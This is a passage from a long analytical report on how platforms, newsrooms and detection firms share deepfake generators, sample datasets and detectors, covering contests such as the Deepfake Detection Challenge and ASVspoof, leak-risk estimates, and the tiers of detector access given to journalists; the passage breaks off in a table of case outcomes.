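### How a sharing scheme could work

Clark did not explain how platforms and newsrooms would use the models, so the steps below are inferred from the experiments with GPT-2, Grover and later detectors. For example, suppose the members expect cloned voices of candidates before an election.

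1. The members obtain a voice generator. A platform trains one, or a developer lends one that is not yet public. It has to be about as good as what abusers will soon have, or the exercise prepares defenders for the wrong fakes.
2. They use it to produce thousands of labelled samples, with varied settings. They then damage the samples as real uploads are damaged, by compressing them, adding noise or playing them through a telephone line. They match them with genuine recordings of the same people and subjects, so that the detector cannot succeed by learning what the clips are about.
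3. They train a detector on both sets and test it on genuine recordings it has not encountered, to find out how many false positives to expect.
4. They test it on the output of other generators, since Nakajima and Mizuno found that a detector can miss almost everything a new model writes.
5. They attack their own detector. One member fine-tunes the generator as an abuser would, for example on a single candidate's speeches, and keeps adjusting it until the detector starts to miss its output.
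6. They add the missed items to the training set, retrain the detector and attack it again, until further rounds bring little improvement.
7. They pass the detector on to newsrooms and smaller platforms. A hosted service with a limit on the number of queries is safer than a download, which would make the detector easier to evade.

Members can do most of this work without sharing a generator, because samples are enough to train and test a detector. OpenAI had published hundreds of thousands of GPT-2 samples a month before Clark testified. Fine-tuning a generator to defeat the detector does require either the weights or a developer willing to run the fine-tuning on its own servers. The case for sharing generators therefore depends on how much defenders learn from attacking their own detectors. Grover's failures on the Middlebury researchers' fine-tuned models suggest that they learn a good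 deal.

Each round of attacks also produces a generator designed to evade the best available detector, and that generator would be more useful to a propagandist than the original model. Only one or two members should hold these generators, and the others can work with samples from them.

### What each side would contribute

Platforms have the computing power to train large models and the engineers to run them. They also know which accounts posted an item, how quickly it spread and whether the same accounts have spread other fakes, none of which a newsroom can learn from the clip. They could not freely hand their users' data to journalists, but they could share conclusions, for example that a clip first appeared on a group of accounts created on the same day. Doermann pointed out that a copy of a video can be recognised across platforms by its signature, as malware can, so one company could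 share its verdict with all the others, which would be an easy place to start.

News organisations have archives of recordings whose origin they know. A national broadcaster may hold decades of original footage of the politicians whom forgers are most likely to imitate, while a platform's uploads are of uncertain origin and may already include fakes. Journalists also know how to check a story by calling the people involved, comparing footage from other cameras and working out where a picture was taken. They can often establish this way whether a clip is false, which a detector cannot do.

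### Money, rivalry and vetting

Clark, a former journalist, told the committee that fact-checking was expensive and that fewer and fewer news organisations were doing well financially. He expected only a few trusted institutions to adopt such tools without outside funding. If platforms paid, newsrooms would depend on companies they report on, and the platforms would probably decide which fakes to prepare for.

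Interviews with 20 people who work in or around newsrooms suggest that sharing archives would be difficult too. For *Could an Alliance of News Organizations Build an LLM for Journalism?* (Iyer, 2025), researchers from Microsoft Research, the Associated Press and other institutions asked them about joining a fictitious "Newsroom Tooling Alliance", which would build a language model owned by its members. Many liked the idea of cooperating to resist technology companies. But large organisations also wanted to use AI better than their rivals, and some people wanted to withhold material such as exclusive investigations and source lists. The researchers proposed letting members choose which data to contribute and paying them according to its size and quality.

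The proposal imagined a model for journalists' everyday work, but newsrooms may find it easier to agree on sharing detectors. A detector works just as well when a rival also uses it, whereas an exclusive story loses its value once a rival has it. Archives are harder to share because publishers now treat them as property to defend against AI companies. The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Daily Telegraph and Sky News formed an AI coalition to get a common standard for the fair use of their output, as IBC reports, rather than to detect fakes.

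Platforms have weaker reasons to join than newsrooms do. Danielle Citron, a law professor who testified beside Clark, explained that US law largely shields platforms from liability for what users post. Platforms also had different rules, so sharing a detector would not have made them respond the same way. YouTube had deleted the Pelosi video, while Facebook had labelled it false and slowed its spread. Clark told the committee that the companies were "groping in the dark" on policy and needed a way to share their policies too.

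Someone would also have to decide who counts as a news organisation. The propaganda site DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet, and RT is a real broadcaster that serves the Russian state. The scheme could admit only members of an established body such as the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, but this would exclude commercial newspapers and most small outlets. Letting a government choose would give it a say over which journalists get the best tools.

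### The risk of a leak

Every additional holder of the weights is another place from which they can leak. Assume that each holder has a 2% chance per year of losing control of them, and that the holders' risks are independent. The chance of at least one leak among *n* holders in *t* years is then

1 − 0.98<sup>*nt*</sup>.

| Holders of the weights | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
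| 4 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 30 | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| 100 | 64% | 87% | 98% |

GPT-2 had four outside partners. A scheme with a few platforms and two dozen newsrooms would have about 30 holders, as Grover's largest model did. The chance of a leak within a year would then be nearly 50%. To keep it below 10%, each holder would have to reduce its yearly risk to about 0.35%.

The 2% is an assumption, but one known leak suggests that it is not unreasonably high. Just over a thousand researchers had Stable Diffusion's weights when they leaked, and none had held them for more than about 12 days. Their combined time with the weights was at most 33 years, so one leak implies a rate of at least 3% per holder per year. A single case is weak evidence for a rate, especially when the case is well known because of the leak. But newspapers are bigger targets for state hackers than most university laboratories,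 so their rate could be higher.

A leak ends the delay for everyone. If *L* is the time until the first leak, the effective delay is min(*D*, *R*, *L*), where *D* is the developer's own delay and *R* is the time until an equivalent model is public. Sharing is safest when *R* is short, because a leak then shortens the delay by only a few months, but early access also gives defenders less extra time. Hosting the generator instead of sharing copies avoids most of the leak risk, though the host can then see what its competitors test.

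OpenAI did not try the arrangement Clark had described. He had told Congress that OpenAI was exploring partnerships with companies as well as universities, but the four GPT-2 partners it named two months later were all academic institutions. Few newsrooms could have accepted the sharing agreement's liability terms.

### Voice companies and detection firms

No group of platforms and news organisations is publicly known to have built the scheme Clark proposed. A private scheme could exist, but it would be hard to keep secret across many newsrooms. The closest arrangements are between companies that make voice generators and companies that sell detectors.

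The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs made a private sharing arrangement in July 2024. Researchers had said that its technology was behind the fake call from President Biden that January. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Tied to Fake Biden Robocall Aims to Combat Misuse* (2024) reports that ElevenLabs gave Reality Defender, a detection company with government and business customers, access to its data and models. ElevenLabs' *Advancing AI Safety with Reality Defender* reproduces Reality Defender's later account of the results. Reality Defender had added more than 295 hours of ElevenLabs speech to its training data, about a fifth of the total, and the arrangement also covered future models. It called the improvement transformative but gave no detection rates from before and after, so outsiders can't tell how much the access helped.

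Reality Defender reached similar agreements with other voice companies. It says Respeecher would give it access to Respeecher's speech models, and Biometric Update's *Reality Defender partners with Hume AI* reports early access to Hume's. In *Why Reality Defender Partners with Generative AI Companies*, Regan writes that studying generators before their public release is perhaps the most valuable part of these partnerships.

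Nvidia's arrangement with Pindrop, which sells voice authentication and fraud detection to banks and call centres, is the best documented. In 2025 Nvidia introduced a family of speech models called Magpie, one of which could copy a voice from a five-second sample. Nvidia says it gave early access to that model to detection companies such as Pindrop. Shahbuddin (2025), in *Pindrop Collaborates with NVIDIA to Protect Against Unauthorized Voice Cloning*, writes that Nvidia withheld voice cloning from the public until safeguards were in place, and describes what Pindrop did in the meantime:

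- It tested its existing detector on a few thousand five-second clips from the generator, and the detector caught more than 90% of them.
- It generated another 8,000 clips, about 11 hours of audio, divided between male and female voices and several languages.
- It altered them to resemble noisy call centres, social media uploads and compressed video calls.
- It retrained the detector, which then caught 99.2%.

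Pindrop reports a "false accept" rate below 1% in both tests and defines it as the share of synthetic clips that pass as genuine. That definition can't fit the first test if the detector missed nearly 10% of the clips, so the rate probably measures genuine speech wrongly flagged as synthetic. If so, a bank that receives a million calls, 1,000 of them synthetic, would miss 8 synthetic calls after the retraining instead of up to 100. It could still wrongly flag almost 10,000 genuine callers, in which case only about one flag in eleven would be correct.

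These are the company's own figures, and it had a commercial reason to publish them, but they still show that one round of preparation needed only a few hours of audio. Pindrop could have done the same work on the day of a public release, so early access spared it the days or weeks in which fraudsters would have had the generator before the detector was ready. Shahbuddin does not mention fine-tuning the generator to evade the detector or testing the retrained detector on other companies' models, the steps for which private access matters most.

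Nvidia has also published weights for a related Magpie model, *magpie_tts_multilingual_357m*. According to the model's documentation, updated in July 2026, the company removed the ability to clone a voice from a short sample "for security reasons". Users can still fine-tune the model on other recordings, so someone might be able to teach it a particular voice with more effort.

Some companies now work on both generation and detection. Resemble AI began as a maker of voice generators and has turned to detection. Its founder, who also has a product to sell, says that knowing how to build generators gives his company a major advantage in spotting clones (Ahmed (2026), in *Why a former voice AI company went all in on deepfake detection*). Grover's developers had argued much the same about text.

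Such partnerships avoid several obstacles to Clark's proposal. One detection company is easier to vet than dozens of newsrooms, few people need access to the generator, and rival voice companies can each work with the same firm without working with one another. But newsrooms must buy the finished detector, and the makers of the generators most useful to abusers may not take part.

### Broadcasters and platforms

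European broadcasters have come closest to carrying out the newsroom part of the proposal. The EBU and Germany's Deutsche Welle took part in vera.ai, a three-year EU-funded project to develop AI tools for fact-checkers. EBU's *And that's a wrap!* (2025) describes workshops in which journalists helped decide what the tools should do and then evaluated them. In an earlier project, AI4Media, Deutsche Welle and the Belgian broadcaster VRT tested verification tools in their own newsrooms, according to the European Commission. Deutsche Welle also plans to share the results of its newer, German-funded projects with other broadcasters after testing them in-house (DW Innovation).

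These projects overcame the shortage of money with public grants, and broadcasters that serve different countries have little reason to compete. Their members share tools, expertise and, through the EBU's Spotlight network, fact-checking work, but they do not train and exchange large generators. The Spotlight members listed by the EBU are all broadcasters or broadcasting organisations, and no major social media platform is a partner.

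Platforms and AI companies cooperate more readily on images of child sexual abuse. In November 2026 OpenAI released a detector for such images that also estimates whether AI generated them. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that OpenAI developed it with help from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and offers it free to vetted organisations through an API. In OpenAI's early tests, reviewers looked at 48% fewer images to find roughly the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI does not share a generator with these organisations, and because the detector is hosted, they have no weights to leak.

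Doermann offered an explanation for this difference in 2019, when he told the committee that companies had already made a serious effort against child abuse images and human trafficking, and that manipulated media lay somewhere between those crimes and satire. Platforms have to decide whether a fake video of a politician is a joke or fair political comment, a question that abuse images don't raise and that a better detector doesn't answer.

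## The Deepfake Detection Challenge: sharing sample videos instead of models

Defenders can train a detector on a generator's output without having the generator, as researchers did with the GPT-2 samples that OpenAI published. Facebook tried this with video in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which it announced on 5 September 2019, less than three months after Clark's testimony. Its partners were Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and academics from eight universities, and Facebook also names Amazon Web Services. Facebook planned to make and label a large collection of face-swapped videos and give them to people competing to build the best detector.

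A steering committee of the Partnership on AI advised on the scoring, the public ranking and access to the entrants' detectors. According to the Partnership's *On AI & Media Integrity*, the committee's members included Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, the BBC, the New York Times and the human-rights group WITNESS. Clark had wanted platforms and news organisations to work together like this, but the committee advised on a contest, for which Facebook made the videos.

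### How Facebook made the videos

Facebook paid 3,426 actors to talk on camera in ordinary surroundings, without professional lighting or make-up, because a deepfake may target someone who is not a public figure. The actors agreed to let software alter their faces. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) points out that several earlier collections used online videos of people who had not given consent.

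Most of the fakes came from an autoencoder, the design behind popular free face-swapping programs. Its encoder reduces a picture of a face to a compact description. Each of two people has a separate decoder, which turns the description back into that person's face. Because the same encoder is used for both people, it learns what their faces have in common, such as pose and lighting. To make a swap, the program encodes a frame showing one person and redraws it with the other person's decoder.

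Each pair of people needs its own model, which takes about a day to train on one graphics processor. The first 857 actors alone could have formed more than 360,000 pairs, which would have taken one processor almost 1,000 years. Facebook paired actors who looked alike and trained 6,683 models, which still took the equivalent of 18 years on one processor. Few research groups could have done that much training themselves, so Facebook's collection saved them from having to.

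Facebook also used several other methods, including some that gave poor results, to represent low-effort forgers. The contest is a good test of how well samples prepare defenders, but because software of this kind was already public, it cannot show how much safer it is to share samples than a model.

In October 2019 Facebook offered a preview of about 5,000 clips to researchers who requested access and accepted its terms. According to *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues, 2019), the company did not tell them how the two face-swapping methods worked because defenders don't normally know a forger's methods. The full collection had three parts.

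| Part | Ten-second clips | Share fake | Contents | What entrants saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 119,154 | 84% | 486 actors | Everything |
| Public test | 4,000 | 50% | 214 other actors, and one method absent from the training set | Their scores |
| Hidden test | 10,000 | 50% | Half from 260 further actors, half from the internet | Nothing until the contest was over |

### Rules and scoring

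The contest ran from 11 December 2019 to 31 March 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Packt, a publisher of programming books, puts the total prizes at $1 million, with $500,000 for the winner. Kaggle tested the submitted programs on the public test and ranked them throughout the contest. Each team could then enter up to two programs for the hidden test, and only the hidden test decided the prizes. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports 2,114 participants and 35,109 submitted models.

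For each video, a program had to give the probability that it was fake. Facebook ranked the programs by log loss, which measures how far these probabilities are from the truth:

log loss = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)],

where *N* is the number of videos, *p* is the program's probability that a video is fake, and *y* is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine video. Lower scores are better. A program that answers 50% every time scores ln 2, or about 0.69. Confident mistakes are expensive: a program that gives a 99% probability adds 0.01 to the sum if the video is fake, but 4.6 if it is genuine. About 40% of the submissions scored worse than 0.69 on the hidden test, so their makers would have done better to answer 50% throughout.

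### Why scores fell on the hidden videos

The best program on the public test was 82.56% accurate. On the hidden test, the winning program, by Selim Seferbekov, was 65.18% accurate, and none reached 70%. VentureBeat reported that Facebook's chief technology officer told reporters "the winning models were 82% accuracy", but that was the best score on the public test, where Seferbekov had come fourth and the other winners had ranked lower.

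| Final place | Team | Place on the public test | Log loss, actors' videos | Log loss, internet videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| 2 | WM | 37 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| 3 | NtechLab | 6 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| 4 | Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| 5 | The Medics | 17 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

Most of the fall came from the internet videos. The five winners did well on new videos of Facebook's actors, but on the internet videos four of them were hardly better than a program that always answers 50%, and NtechLab was slightly worse than that program. NtechLab had the best score of the five on the actors' videos, while the two teams with the worst scores there did best on the internet videos.

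The programs had still learned something, since Dolhansky and colleagues report that the best models reached an AUC of 0.734 on the internet videos. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine video, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC was well above 0.5 but the log loss was close to that of guessing, the programs' scores were probably too confident on videos unlike those they had trained on.

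Fortune (2020) suggested that Facebook's fakes differed subtly from those in circulation. Facebook had also chosen some difficult genuine videos, such as make-up tutorials, and added new distortions to the hidden test, including a filter that puts a dog's nose on a face. The distortions can't explain much of the fall in accuracy, because the programs did well on the actors' videos.

The public ranking probably made matters worse. For almost four months entrants could submit a program, see its score and adjust it. The public test contained only actors' videos made in much the same way as the training set, so programs could score well by learning features specific to Facebook's fakes. WM's rise from 37th place to second suggests that small differences on the public test meant little.

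A platform could still have used Seferbekov's program for the clearest cases. At a setting that caught 10% of the internet fakes, 98% of its flags were correct, but only 54% were correct at a setting that caught 90%. Fakes are much rarer on a real platform than in the test, so Dolhansky and colleagues calculate a weighted precision:

weighted precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *α* × *FP*),

where *TP* is the number of fakes the program flags, *FP* is the number of genuine videos it flags, and *α* is how many times more common genuine videos are, relative to fakes, than in the test. With their value of 100 for *α*, the 98% falls to about 33% and the 54% to about 1%. They thought that fakes might in reality be rarer than one video in a million, which would make both figures far lower.

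### Who should get the detectors

The Partnership on AI's *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge* concluded that journalists and fact-checkers needed better access to detectors, but that people making malicious fakes must not get them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) of that report describes one solution, a staged release in which selected organisations get the detector's code immediately and the public gets it 6 to 12 months later.

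Researchers at three universities attacked the winning programs to find their weaknesses, and by 12 June 2020, ten weeks after the contest closed, Facebook was helping the winners publish their code. It also planned to publish the actors' original footage, which it said would help researchers develop new ways to generate and detect fakes. Others could use the contest's videos too, and Microsoft later tested its Video Authenticator on them.

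### Google's speech samples and ASVspoof

Google had already shared samples of synthetic speech. In January 2019 it had its speech models read thousands of phrases from newspaper articles in 68 synthetic voices (Stanton 2019, *Advancing research on fake audio detection*). It gave the recordings to entrants in ASVspoof, a series of contests to protect systems that recognise people by their voices. *Contributing Data to Deepfake Detection Research* (Dufour and Gully 2019) reports that more than 150 organisations downloaded the recordings during the contest and that Google then made them public. Google could share the recordings this widely because it did not release the models.

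The contest's organisers built their main database with 17 speech systems, some from companies such as Google. Entrants received speech from six of these systems to train their detectors, and the test added the other 11. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) reports the equal error rates of two basic detectors. This is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. For one detector it was 0.43% on the six familiar systems and 9.57% on the test.

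A small change to a generator could make this detector much less accurate. Two of the unfamiliar systems differed only in their last step, which turns a description of the sound into an audible recording. The detector's error rate was 0.08% for one and 15.16% for the other, whose speech listeners could hardly distinguish from the real speakers'. But the system that fooled the detector most often, with an error rate of 26.15%, was easy for listeners to spot.

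A defender who has the generator can swap such a component and find the weakness before an attacker does, but a defender who has only samples must wait for somebody to make new ones. The organisers of a later edition tried to reduce this disadvantage. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) explains that contributors tested their fakes against stand-in detectors, and that the contest included recordings altered specifically to fool a detector for the first time. The test contained 16 kinds of attack, and the organisers compressed recordings as telephone and storage systems do, according to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025). The attacks badly weakened the basic detectors, but the entrants' detectors did substantially better.

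In this arrangement, a few people with generators try to fool a detector, and everyone else gets the resulting videos. This provides some of the benefits that sharing models privately would, but the videos can't change in response to the detectors that entrants build from them.

### Hwang's deepfake "zoo"

Tim Hwang, who had led Google's public policy work on AI, thought the supply of samples would determine which deepfakes were dangerous. In *Deepfakes*, a report for NATO's centre for strategic communications, Hwang (2020) argued that a popular face-swapping app leaves many examples online, so its fakes become easier to detect as more people use it. He worried more about a well-funded campaign that builds its own generator and holds the fakes back until a crucial moment, when defenders have no samples.

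In another 2020 report, for Georgetown University, Hwang proposed a deepfake "zoo". Platforms, researchers and companies would collect synthetic media as it appeared online and make it freely available. The zoo would keep growing, contain what forgers actually make, and not need any developer's cooperation. But it could collect a fake only after somebody had published it, so it would help defenders catch up but not prepare in advance. By Hwang's reasoning, it would not help against a generator whose owner held its fakes in reserve.

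The zoo would also raise a consent problem, which Facebook avoided by paying actors. Many real deepfakes are sexual images of people who never agreed to them, and making the collection freely available would spread them further. At least that part of the zoo would need to be restricted to vetted users.

### Samples or models

Samples are much safer to share than a generator, because leaked samples do not end the delay before the generator's public release. Rival companies can contribute samples without giving away their models. Samples are also nearly enough for detection when defenders know which generator they face, as Pindrop's work on Nvidia's voice model suggests.

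Sample videos are a poor substitute for the model when an attacker fine-tunes the generator, so a few defenders still need access to the model. Samples also need regular replacement. The Partnership on AI's report recommended frequent contests because methods change within months, but Facebook ran its hidden test only once, on the detectors of spring 2020.

### Scores on new generators

Detectors still score well on a contest's own material. Biometric Update reports that the winner of the image section of a 2024 contest, co-hosted by the Chinese company Ant Digital Technologies, was 97% accurate. The British government and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, organised another Deepfake Detection Challenge and created two million samples for it, according to Identity Week.

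Detectors score much lower on fakes in circulation. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected images, audio and video that people had shared during 2024. Detectors had AUCs close to 1 on academic collections, many of which used outdated methods. According to the summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on the new material, which would leave them close to guessing, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

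The same summary describes similar trouble with still images. Leading detectors did little better than chance on a set of community-made images that had deceived people. In another test, simple reductions in picture quality defeated most open-source detectors. Even a collection of millions of images from eight generators was flawed, because compression and resolution gave detectors clues unrelated to how the images were made.

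*DF26* (2026) tested published detectors on videos from generators they had not trained on. Two detectors with AUCs of 94.3 and 92.3 out of 100 on an older benchmark scored only 49.8 and 63.1 on the new videos, so the first did no better than chance. Videos generated from a picture were harder for both people and detectors to recognise as fake than videos generated from a written description. This makes impersonation harder to detect, because a forger who wants a video of a particular person will usually start from a photograph.

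These tests used the detectors as published, so they measure how much performance suffers when the training samples are old. They do not show how well the same detectors would work after training on the new generators' output. Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment with text suggests that such training could make a very large difference.

Samples can also go out of date because criminals' aims change. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, argues that researchers spent nearly a decade preparing for face swaps and talking heads of public figures, while the harms that arrived were substantially different. This criticism applies only in part to Facebook's contest. Facebook filmed unknown people in ordinary rooms because private individuals might be targets, and more than half of the sexual deepfakes that Cui and colleagues found on 4chan showed people who were not celebrities. But the contest's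 fakes were face swaps, and a detector that looks for the edges of a swapped face will not find them in a video generated from scratch.

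## Deepfake detectors for selected newsrooms

After Facebook's contest, the Partnership on AI wanted better detectors to reach journalists but not forgers. Microsoft tried to do this in September 2020, two months before the US presidential election, with its detector Video Authenticator. Microsoft did not offer the tool to the public. News outlets, political campaigns and other organisations involved in the election could get it only through Reality Defender 2020, an initiative run by the AI Foundation, a part-commercial, part-nonprofit enterprise in San Francisco.

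### Microsoft's Video Authenticator

A face-swapping program has to blend the edge of the new face into the original picture. Microsoft's Video Authenticator looked for this boundary, and for slight fading or changes in grey tones that a person might not notice. *New steps to combat disinformation* (Burt and Horvitz, 2020) explains that the tool gave the percentage chance that an item was a fake, and updated it for each frame as a video played. Microsoft trained the tool on FaceForensics++, a public collection of 1,000 video sequences with faces altered by four automated methods, and tested it on videos from Facebook's contest.

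Microsoft would not say how accurate the tool was, what it cost or how to get it, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft deepfake software combats election propaganda*. Brandon Purcell, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned that if it was only about as accurate as the contest's winner, at 65%, it would miss many fakes and wrongly flag many genuine items. Security would be a weak reason for withholding the accuracy figure, because a forger could learn very little from an overall error rate about which fakes will pass. Without that rate, an editor can't decide how much to trust a score of 80%.

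Burt and Horvitz thought it inevitable that deepfakes would beat conventional detectors, and presented the tool as short-term help for the election. For the longer term, they announced a way for publishers to attach certificates to their files, so that a reader's browser could confirm who made them and that nobody had changed them since. Microsoft planned to test this kind of provenance metadata with the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the New York Times.

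Microsoft seems not to have released the detector more widely. In *Does anyone know how to use Microsoft Video Authenticator?* (Park, 2023), a thread on Microsoft's support forum, a Microsoft employee who moderates the forum answered unofficially that they thought the company had never made it generally available because of changes to its responsible AI policy.

Reality Defender lasted longer. Welcome to the Jungle, a jobs site, says it grew out of the AI Foundation, and Reality Defender dates its founding as a company to 2021. The company later got access to ElevenLabs' voice models. Biometric Update's *New Reality Defender Ethics Committee not mere theater, says CEO* reports that in 2026 it set up an ethics committee to consider how to express uncertainty in a verdict, how to handle false positives and who may see flagged items. Microsoft had relied on the Reality Defender initiative in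 2020 to guide newsrooms through much the same questions.

### The detection dilemma

The restriction on Video Authenticator makes sense because access to a detector makes it easier to fool. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, point out that if anybody can query a detector without limit, a forger can keep submitting versions of a fake until one passes. Against a detector that is 99.9% accurate, they estimate, this would take 1,000 attempts on average. If *a* is the share of fakes the detector catches and *n* is the number of attempts, then

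chance that at least one version passes = 1 − *a*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Share of fakes caught | 20 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2% | 63% |
| 95% | 64% | Almost 100% |

Limiting each user to 20 checks would therefore protect a very good detector but do little for a mediocre one. These figures are rough because the formula treats the attempts as independent, which they would not be in practice.

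Leibowicz and colleagues developed their argument with ten people from news organisations, technology companies, research and human-rights work. They considered several kinds of forger, including a teenager who embarrasses schoolmates, a propagandist who runs 30 online groups and an official backed by a state intelligence service. Restricting access to a detector hinders the teenager and the propagandist much more than the official, because they depend on tools that other people build. The official can steal a reporter's password, but if the detector runs on its owner's servers, the owner may notice a sudden rise in queries and close the account.

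Using a detector can also reveal information to forgers. If a platform removes a fake immediately, the forger learns that the detector caught it. A delayed response reveals less, and counting fakes only for internal statistics reveals nothing. Leibowicz and colleagues therefore recommend using the best detectors sparingly, on items that could affect millions of people. Newsrooms face a harder problem than platforms because journalists need to publish their findings and explain how they reached them.

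Too much secrecy is also harmful, because researchers lose interest in a field whose best work they can't see, and most defenders miss the latest improvements. Secrecy also does not help against unfamiliar fakes, as Facebook's hidden test showed. Leibowicz and colleagues found no single best policy. They suggested that a few trusted developers share the strongest detectors, while civil society organisations vet journalists and give them limited accounts on weaker ones. Journalists could pass potentially very harmful items to the people with stronger detectors. The vetting organisations would have a reason to admit as many people as possible, but would lose their own access if they were careless.

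### Six levels of access

Two of the three researchers then worked with Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Sam Gregory of WITNESS, after a workshop with about 50 organisations. *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (Stray, Ovadya and colleagues, 2021) orders the options for access from most open to most closed.

| Level | What the user gets | Main risk or drawback |
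|---|---|---|
| 1. Complete access | Source code, training data and working software | A forger can find the detector's method and its blind spots |
| 2. Software to download | Unlimited use on the user's own computer | A forger who gets a copy can take it apart and test fakes without limit |
| 3. Open service | Anyone can upload an item for analysis | Without limits on use, forgers can test fakes repeatedly, though the owner can monitor and revoke access |
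| 4. Secured service | Vetted users can upload items to a well-protected server | A forger may take over a user's account, though the owner can spot unusual activity and suspend it |
| 5. Detection on demand | The user sends an item to an organisation with better access | Slow, and limited by the experts' time |
| 6. Developers only | Nothing | Journalists get no help, and the detector can still miss unfamiliar fakes |

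Stray and colleagues name no risks for the last two levels, so those entries are inferences. Delay can be a serious drawback during elections. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's guide *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* describes a fake recording of a Slovak opposition leader that appeared in 2023, just before the legal two-day silence ahead of the vote. The country's media could do little to rebut it during the silence. An expert's answer three days later would have come after the election.

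The levels resemble Solaiman's scale for generators, but the balance of risks is different. A leaked generator lets people make more fakes, while a leaked detector mainly helps them get fakes past that detector, which its owner can replace. A developer can therefore share detectors somewhat more freely than generators, provided that it keeps updating them.

Stray and colleagues left it to later workshops to work out who gets access to detectors, what kind of access they get, and how they are chosen. Technology companies make most detectors and civil society groups are the main users, so without an agreed procedure the makers decide all three. Since then, groups offering detectors to journalists have settled these questions in different ways.

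### GODDS and TrueMedia

Northwestern University opened the Global Online Deepfake Detection System (GODDS) to a limited number of verified journalists in July 2024. It is free, but applicants need an official email address from a news organisation, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Deepfake-Detection System Is Now Live* (2024). The journalist uploads an image, recording or video, and then:

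1. The system runs the item through a set of detectors, about 20 of them for audio.
2. It extracts technical data from the file, transcribes and if necessary translates any speech, and searches for related pictures, news articles and social media posts about the person shown.
3. An analyst weighs the detectors' scores against their past accuracy, considers the context, and writes a report.
4. The system emails the report to the journalist.

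*GODDS* (Postiglione, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) uses the fake call from President Biden to New Hampshire voters to show why an analyst is needed. Several of the most reliable detectors rated the call as fake, but others rated it as possibly real, and a newsroom that had used only one of the latter might have reported that the call was genuine. The arrangement also largely avoids the detection dilemma, because a forger who tricked the university into accepting an application would still have to wait for a person to review each attempt.

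By the time of that paper, the system had served over 50 journalists in a dozen countries. Postiglione and colleagues report only positive feedback, but do not say how often the analysts were right. The system is limited to well-known people, organisations and events, because there is too little context about others. It was still open only to working journalists in late 2026, according to Northwestern Security & AI Lab's *Global Online Deepfake Detection System*.

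The nonprofit TrueMedia.org released its detector to media organisations in April 2024 and to the general public in September. Its founder was Oren Etzioni, whose former institute had helped build Grover. In January 2025 TrueMedia.org closed the service and made its technology open source. The high cost of running the service played a part, according to GeekWire's *TrueMedia.org plans to shutter and open source its AI deepfake detector*. On Stray and colleagues' scale, the detector went from level 4 to level 1 in nine months.

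Publishing the code would have been risky for a detector that people still relied on, because it shows forgers how the detector works. But without money for the service, the technology would probably have gone unused if the code had stayed private. Published code, like published weights, doesn't update itself, so somebody else would have to retrain the detectors as new generators appeared.

*We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025) reports that TrueMedia analysed more than 60,000 items in under a year. A system that needs an analyst for every item could handle far fewer. TrueMedia's users also supplied some of the fakes in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, the dataset on which published detectors performed badly. A service for journalists can therefore collect the real-world samples that Hwang wanted for his deepfake zoo.

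Anyone can upload an item to the University at Buffalo's DeepFake-o-Meter and choose among several detection algorithms, each of which returns a percentage (University at Buffalo, *UB's DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection*, 2024). The university is honest in making no strong claims about the result, but this leaves the hardest part of the work, deciding what several conflicting percentages mean, to the person with the least training.

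### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

WITNESS, which trains people to document human-rights abuses on video, created the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force for local reporters and fact-checkers without access to forensic experts. The Force sends the suspicious items they submit to specialists in image, audio and video forensics, who volunteer their time and detectors. In early 2024, it had about 40 experts in 15 teams. Its manager, shirin anlen, told GIJN that it was less likely to take requests from the New York Times or the Guardian because they have their own investigators.

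This form of access corresponds to level 5. The journalist receives an explanation and may use it in any way, but does not operate the detector. WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* gives three reasons for the design: frontline workers lacked access to experts, the available detectors were unreliable, and their results were hard to interpret. Giving journalists an account on a detector would partly solve the first problem but not the other two.

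The Force has only 40 volunteers. In its pilot year, its experts examined dozens of items and chose six important cases for deep investigation, four of them audio recordings. WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, a form for people who wanted to join, made expansion depend on money and the partners' capacity. Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* reports that the detection company IdentifAI counted 3,165 deepfake incidents worldwide in March 2026. IdentifAI has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers, but even a tenth of that total would be far too many for the Force to handle.

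### How detectors did in real cases

*TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2026) reviews the cases that the Force analysed between March 2023 and April 2025, along with interviews with its experts and the fact-checkers who had asked for help. Detectors worked best on clear recordings close to the original, such as a deepfake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president speaking directly to the camera, but most items were of much lower quality.

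| Item | What happened |
|---|---|
| Philippines: video purporting to show the president taking cocaine | The picture quality was too poor for detectors to work |
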